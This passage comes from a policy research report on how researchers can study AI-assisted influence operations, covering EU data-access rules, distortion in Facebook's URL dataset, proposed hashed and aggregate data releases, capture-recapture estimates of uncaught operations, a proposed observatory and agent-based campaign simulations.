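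The audit used one account on each platform, and both companies have changed their rules several times since, so the exact figures may be out of date. Researchers also had to work inside the companies' own computing environments, where the limit could be as low as about 1,000 requests a day.

The European Commission has begun to enforce the rule. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, about €40 million of it for failing to give researchers access to data. The rest was for X's paid blue ticks and its database of adverts. The Commission also reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had broken the same rule with burdensome procedures and unreliable data. Penalties can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, but they come long after an influence operation aimed at an election is over. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, reports that the Commission reached a preliminary finding about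 scam adverts on Meta's platforms more than two and a half years after it opened the investigation.

Article 40 also provides for access to internal data, such as records of which posts a platform showed to whom. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and data security and then sends the platform a request. The platform can ask the regulator to amend the request if releasing the data would reveal trade secrets or weaken its security. That exception could matter a great deal for research on influence operations, because a platform could describe almost anything about how it catches them as a security matter.

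Researchers outside Europe get much less access. Some platforms reject projects that aren't solely about risks within the EU, which would rule out a study of "No Bell". Faust and Arnaudo (2025), in *The World's Growing Information Black Box*, note that TikTok offers its research tool only to people in the United States and Europe. They also describe a civic group in Iraq where ten employees had CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook. Meta replaced it with a tool that requires approval from a research ethics board, which few such groups have, and only one of the ten got access. In their survey, 21 of 28 respondents said research had become harder. With so few respondents, all from a network of activists, the survey is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are.

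Even with better access to public data, anyone studying how operators use AI would depend on what AI companies choose to reveal, because operators' prompts were never public.

### How a privacy safeguard can mislead

Companies often protect privacy by leaving out rare items, but this can badly distort the remaining data, as Facebook's URL dataset shows. In 2020 Facebook gave approved researchers data on 38 million web links that people had shared between January 2017 and July 2019, including how many users in each demographic group had clicked on them. It added random noise to the counts, and it left out links that fewer than about 100 users had shared publicly in order to exclude things like links to family photo albums.

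Allen, Mobius and colleagues (*Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, 2021) compared Facebook's data with the research company Nielsen's records of every page a representative panel of Americans visited on their desktop computers. In December 2018, fake news sites received 10% of the clicks in Facebook's data but only 2.5% of the panel's clicks from Facebook. To find out why, they drew 1,000 links from the panel and checked which ones were also in Facebook's data.

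| Kind of site | Share of the panel's clicks | Share of those links in Facebook's data | Share of clicks among links found there | Share of clicks in Facebook's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| Other news | 24% | 50% | 39% | 38% |
| Everything else | 74% | 23% | 55% | 52% |

The cut-off removed most of the links to shops, games and personal pages, because people click on these without sharing them publicly. It removed few of the fake news links, which publishers design for sharing. Out of every 100 clicks, about 2 on fake news, 12 on other news and 17 on everything else remained, so fake news made up 2 of the remaining 31, or about 7%. The random noise did not distort this share, because it averages out over large totals.

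The remaining gap between 7% and 10% could come from phones, which the panel didn't cover, or from chance. There is clearly some exaggeration, but 2.5% of a sample of 1,000 is only 25 cases, so it could be threefold or sixfold.

Leaving links with few public shares out of a dataset could hide an influence operation. Allen and colleagues note that links spread through adverts rarely get many public shares, so a dataset with such a cut-off would exaggerate fake news overall but largely miss a campaign like Doppelganger, which relied on adverts. Lowering the cut-off to 50 or 10 shares might not help much, since most of the distortion in a related test appeared between zero public shares and one. They suggest dropping the cut-off and relying on added noise to protect privacy, or giving only the website's name for rare links.

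A similar problem affects a newer proposal from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, to open "high-influence" public data to researchers. Faust and Arnaudo, who helped to shape it, say a post would qualify if it had 10,000 views or was in the top 2% of weekly views within a language or region. This threshold would mislead someone trying to find out how often operations fail, though it makes sense for a fact-checker deciding what to look at during an election. Of the six AI-written tweets that OpenAI traced to one Rybar prompt, the most viewed would easily qualify, but the one with 57 views almost certainly wouldn't.

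### Privacy, secrecy, legal risk and cost

Caution matters most when a release could identify people who did nothing wrong. Reddit's list of suspected Russian accounts included a digital artist who posted about roses, and any archive of replies contains the words of people who didn't know they were talking to a fake account. Releasing prompts is riskier, because operators paste in other people's messages, names and photographs. The Chinese user's status reports described pressure on dissidents and their families, and publishing them in full could have helped the people applying that pressure.

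Companies also worry about teaching operators how to avoid detection. This is a good reason to withhold the signals that gave an operation away, such as a shared device or payment card, but a weaker reason to withhold the list of removed accounts, which the operators already know. After Meta removed an Iranian network, the operators came back with hastily made accounts that did little except comment. They had evidently learned from the removal itself, months before Meta published its report.

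Publishing can also carry legal risk. A platform that calls a marketing firm a propagandist may have to defend that in court, and one that hands over personal data may break privacy law. Companies deal with this partly by shifting the risk to researchers. According to Bekavac and Mayer, some platforms' terms make researchers liable or require them to submit drafts before publication. Researchers should not need a platform's permission to report that it missed an obvious operation.

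Sharing data costs companies money and brings them little in return. Faust and Arnaudo argue that platforms have come to see independent research as an expense that mainly produces criticism. They also note that researchers in poorer countries now pay data fees with grant money that used to fund analysis. Any proposal for better sharing therefore has to be cheap enough for companies to adopt voluntarily, or a regulator has to require it.

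### Five releases that would answer specific questions

| Release | Question it would help to answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed text of generated posts | How much of a leak or archive did a company's models write? | Short texts can match by chance |
| A shared identifier for each operation | Are two companies describing the same operation? | Operations split and merge |
| Counts of cases examined and not published | How selective are the published cases? | Companies define a case differently |
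| Exposure logs for vetted researchers | Did seeing the posts change anyone's views? | Privacy, and too few people who saw them |
| Null findings | How often did a company look and find nothing? | A careless search also finds nothing |

An AI company could hash every text it generated for a banned operation and publish the hashes. Anyone with a leaked comment could then hash it the same way and look for a match, and the company wouldn't have to reveal the other texts. This would let outsiders check the comments in the Social Design Agency's files against the text OpenAI's models generated.

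Hashes of whole texts would stop matching after the smallest edit, such as the removal of em dashes from the article on the Ghanaian website. A company could instead ignore punctuation and hash every run of eight consecutive words. A 40-word post has 33 such runs. Replacing one word in the middle changes the eight runs that contain it and leaves 25 intact, enough to recognise the post.

Short comments are harder to share as hashes. A ten-word comment has only three runs, a real person might have written the same words, and anyone can uncover a short hashed text by hashing guesses until one matches. A company might reasonably leave out everything under 15 words, but that would repeat Facebook's mistake, because the release would contain nearly all of an operation's articles and hardly any of its comments. The company could limit the damage by publishing how many texts it left out, by length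 and operation.

Labs and platforms could give each influence operation a shared reference number, so they can tell whether they are discussing the same one. Software flaws have had such numbers since 1999. Shared numbers would have linked "No Bell" to Meta's unnamed Russian network, and shown that Anthropic's "influence-as-a-service" case involved an actor OpenAI had already banned. Companies could use the same number without agreeing on who was responsible.

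Someone would still have to decide where one operation ends and another begins. Meta says Doppelganger turned from a single large campaign into several smaller ones, some run by the Social Design Agency and others by ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government. The system would need to record when one operation grew out of another.

Companies could publish a few totals covering all the suspicious clusters they examine, including those they don't report on. Suppose a company examines 60 clusters in a year, judges 20 of them innocent and publishes 10 of the 40 real ones. All 10 used AI-generated video, but only 12 of the 40 did. A reader of the report would think that all operations used AI video, when the true share among the cases found was 30%. The totals would correct this with little work and no risk to anyone's privacy. A company could open or merge cases to make its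 totals look better, but even imperfect totals would be better than none.

After removing an operation's posts, a platform could keep a record of who had seen them. With respondents' consent, it could match that record to a survey panel inside a secure system. Researchers could then make a comparison like the one Eady and colleagues made for 2016, without recording people's feeds themselves. In Europe, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is the obvious legal route.

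The main obstacle is that most operations reach too few people. If one user in 1,000 saw the posts, a panel of 10,000 would include only about ten people who had seen them. The platform could invite people from the log, but they would have no earlier answers to compare with, and people who see propaganda tend to differ from those who don't. Logs would therefore be worth keeping mainly for the few operations with large audiences, but platforms would have to keep them before anyone knew which operations those were.

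Companies could report searches that found nothing, which they rarely do now. If Meta sent OpenAI the indicators for ten networks and OpenAI found activity from two, its report would probably mention only those two. Reporting the other eight would suggest that most of the networks used other companies' models or none. Null findings would also help address the suspicion that OpenAI looks harder for campaigns against data centres than for campaigns in favour of them, provided the company explained how it had searched for each.

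Companies could start by sharing identifiers, totals and null findings, which need no personal data. Sharing hashed text would take more care, and sharing exposure logs would probably require a regulator's involvement.

### Estimating how many operations nobody caught

Shared identifiers would also make it possible to attempt the calculation that ecologists use for fish. Suppose two companies each publish a list of operations from the same year, and the lists are independent. If the first company has n₁ operations, the second has n₂, and m appear on both, the estimated total is:

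N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If two companies each list 40 operations and 10 appear on both lists, the first company caught a quarter of the operations the second caught. If it also caught a quarter of all operations, there were 160 in total.

Suppose the first company passes on ten tips about operations the second had missed, and the second confirms them all. Its list grows to 50 and the overlap to 20, so the estimate falls to 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. The estimate has dropped by more than a third, even though the number of operations hasn't changed and the second company is now finding more of them.

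If each company marked the cases that began with a tip, as both did for "No Bell", a researcher could remove the ten tipped cases and get back to the estimate of 160. That estimate may be too high, because the second company might have later found some of the ten itself. If it would have found three, the right figures are 43 operations and an overlap of 13, which give an estimate of 132. With tips marked, the researcher could at least report a range from 100 to 160.

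Even with no tips, the lists wouldn't be independent, because clumsy operations are easier for everyone to catch. The invented example from the start of this report had 60 clumsy operations and 40 careful ones. If two companies working separately each catch half of the clumsy ones and 5% of the careful ones, each list has 32 operations, with about 15 in common. The estimate is then about 68, although the true total is 100.

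An operation that neither OpenAI nor Meta could have caught doesn't count. One example is a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines and posts only on Telegram.

The estimate is also very sensitive to chance and matching errors when few operations are shared. In the first example, chance alone gives a standard error of about 38, so the total might easily be 100 or 230. If researchers missed two of the ten shared operations because the companies had used different names, the estimate would rise from 160 to 200.

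Tips and clumsiness both push the estimate down, so if the matching is good, researchers could treat the result as a rough minimum. That would still be more than anyone can learn from the lists the companies publish now.

### An independent observatory

Somebody would have to assign the identifiers, hold the totals and do the matching. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes an observatory for AI influence operations. Its main concern is swarms, groups of AI agents that keep stable identities and work towards a shared goal. A swarm might look like unrelated people on each platform, and only somebody with data from several platforms could see the coordination.

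The companies have little reason to investigate a random sample of accounts instead of following tips, but an observatory could do so. This would give researchers a second list that was closer to independent of the first. A random sample would include few operation accounts, though, as the earlier example of 100 in a million shows, so the observatory would need either a very large sample or a way to sample suspicious accounts more heavily while recording each account's chance of being selected.

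The most serious objection is that an observatory can analyse only what companies give it. Twitter's research consortium stopped receiving data within weeks of the company changing owners. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which did similar work with several platforms, lost much of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations. A new institution would need a legal right to the data, and funding that doesn't depend on the companies or a single government.

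Another problem with giving governments joint control is that some members of an intergovernmental body would be investigating themselves. Meta says it has removed influence networks originating in 81 countries, including state-linked ones run by people associated with the French military and by the Pakistani military. Member governments might not be able to stop the body from publishing, but they could learn which of their own operations it had noticed.

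A central store of prompts and private messages would also attract hackers. The observatory could avoid much of this risk by starting as a register of identifiers, totals and hashes, while the companies keep the underlying data and let vetted researchers consult it. A register couldn't find hidden swarms, but it could be running long before the legal questions about sharing the underlying data were settled.

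### Simulated campaigns

Some researchers simulate campaigns because real data is scarce. Three of the people behind the observatory proposal also helped build IO Factory, in which AI agents play both the propagandists and the public on an artificial social network of up to 100,000 users. It records every post, who saw it and how their opinions changed, which is a more complete record than any platform has released. It also compares each run with a matching one without propagandists.

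In the simulations, trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose when the propagandists promoted them, and trust in public institutions fell when the propagandists attacked it. But the designers choose the rule that decides whether a post changes a simulated person's mind. In the campaign against public institutions, 90% of the recorded exposures changed a simulated person's opinion, compared with about 30% in the campaigns on Russia and insects. The effects were statistically significant over 13 repeated runs, which shows that the simulation gives consistent results but doesn't show that real people would behave the same way.

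The simulated propagandists also found an audience much more easily than real ones do. About half of the simulated public interacted with them, whereas the median respondent in Eady and colleagues' study of real Twitter feeds in 2016 had seen no Russian posts in the last month of the campaign. Most documented operations fail at distribution, which the simulation makes easy. Olejnik and colleagues say that conclusions about the world outside the simulation would require calibration against real observations. Simulations therefore can't replace the real data that researchers lack.

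Simulations are better suited to testing methods. Because the true number of operations is known, researchers could measure how far off the overlap formula is when companies share tips or when some operations are careful. They could apply a 100-share cut-off and see which campaigns disappeared. They could also test a detector on data in which every fake account is labelled. In Twitter's archive, accounts from any operation Twitter missed count as ordinary users.

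A detector that performed well in a simulation might only have learned to recognise the simulator's style. Olejnik and colleagues found in preliminary runs that changing the underlying language model could change the narratives, so a test would have to use several models. Operators might also use the same software to rehearse their campaigns. They probably wouldn't learn much from it about real audiences, for the same reasons researchers don't, but they could practise coordinating accounts without triggering a detector.
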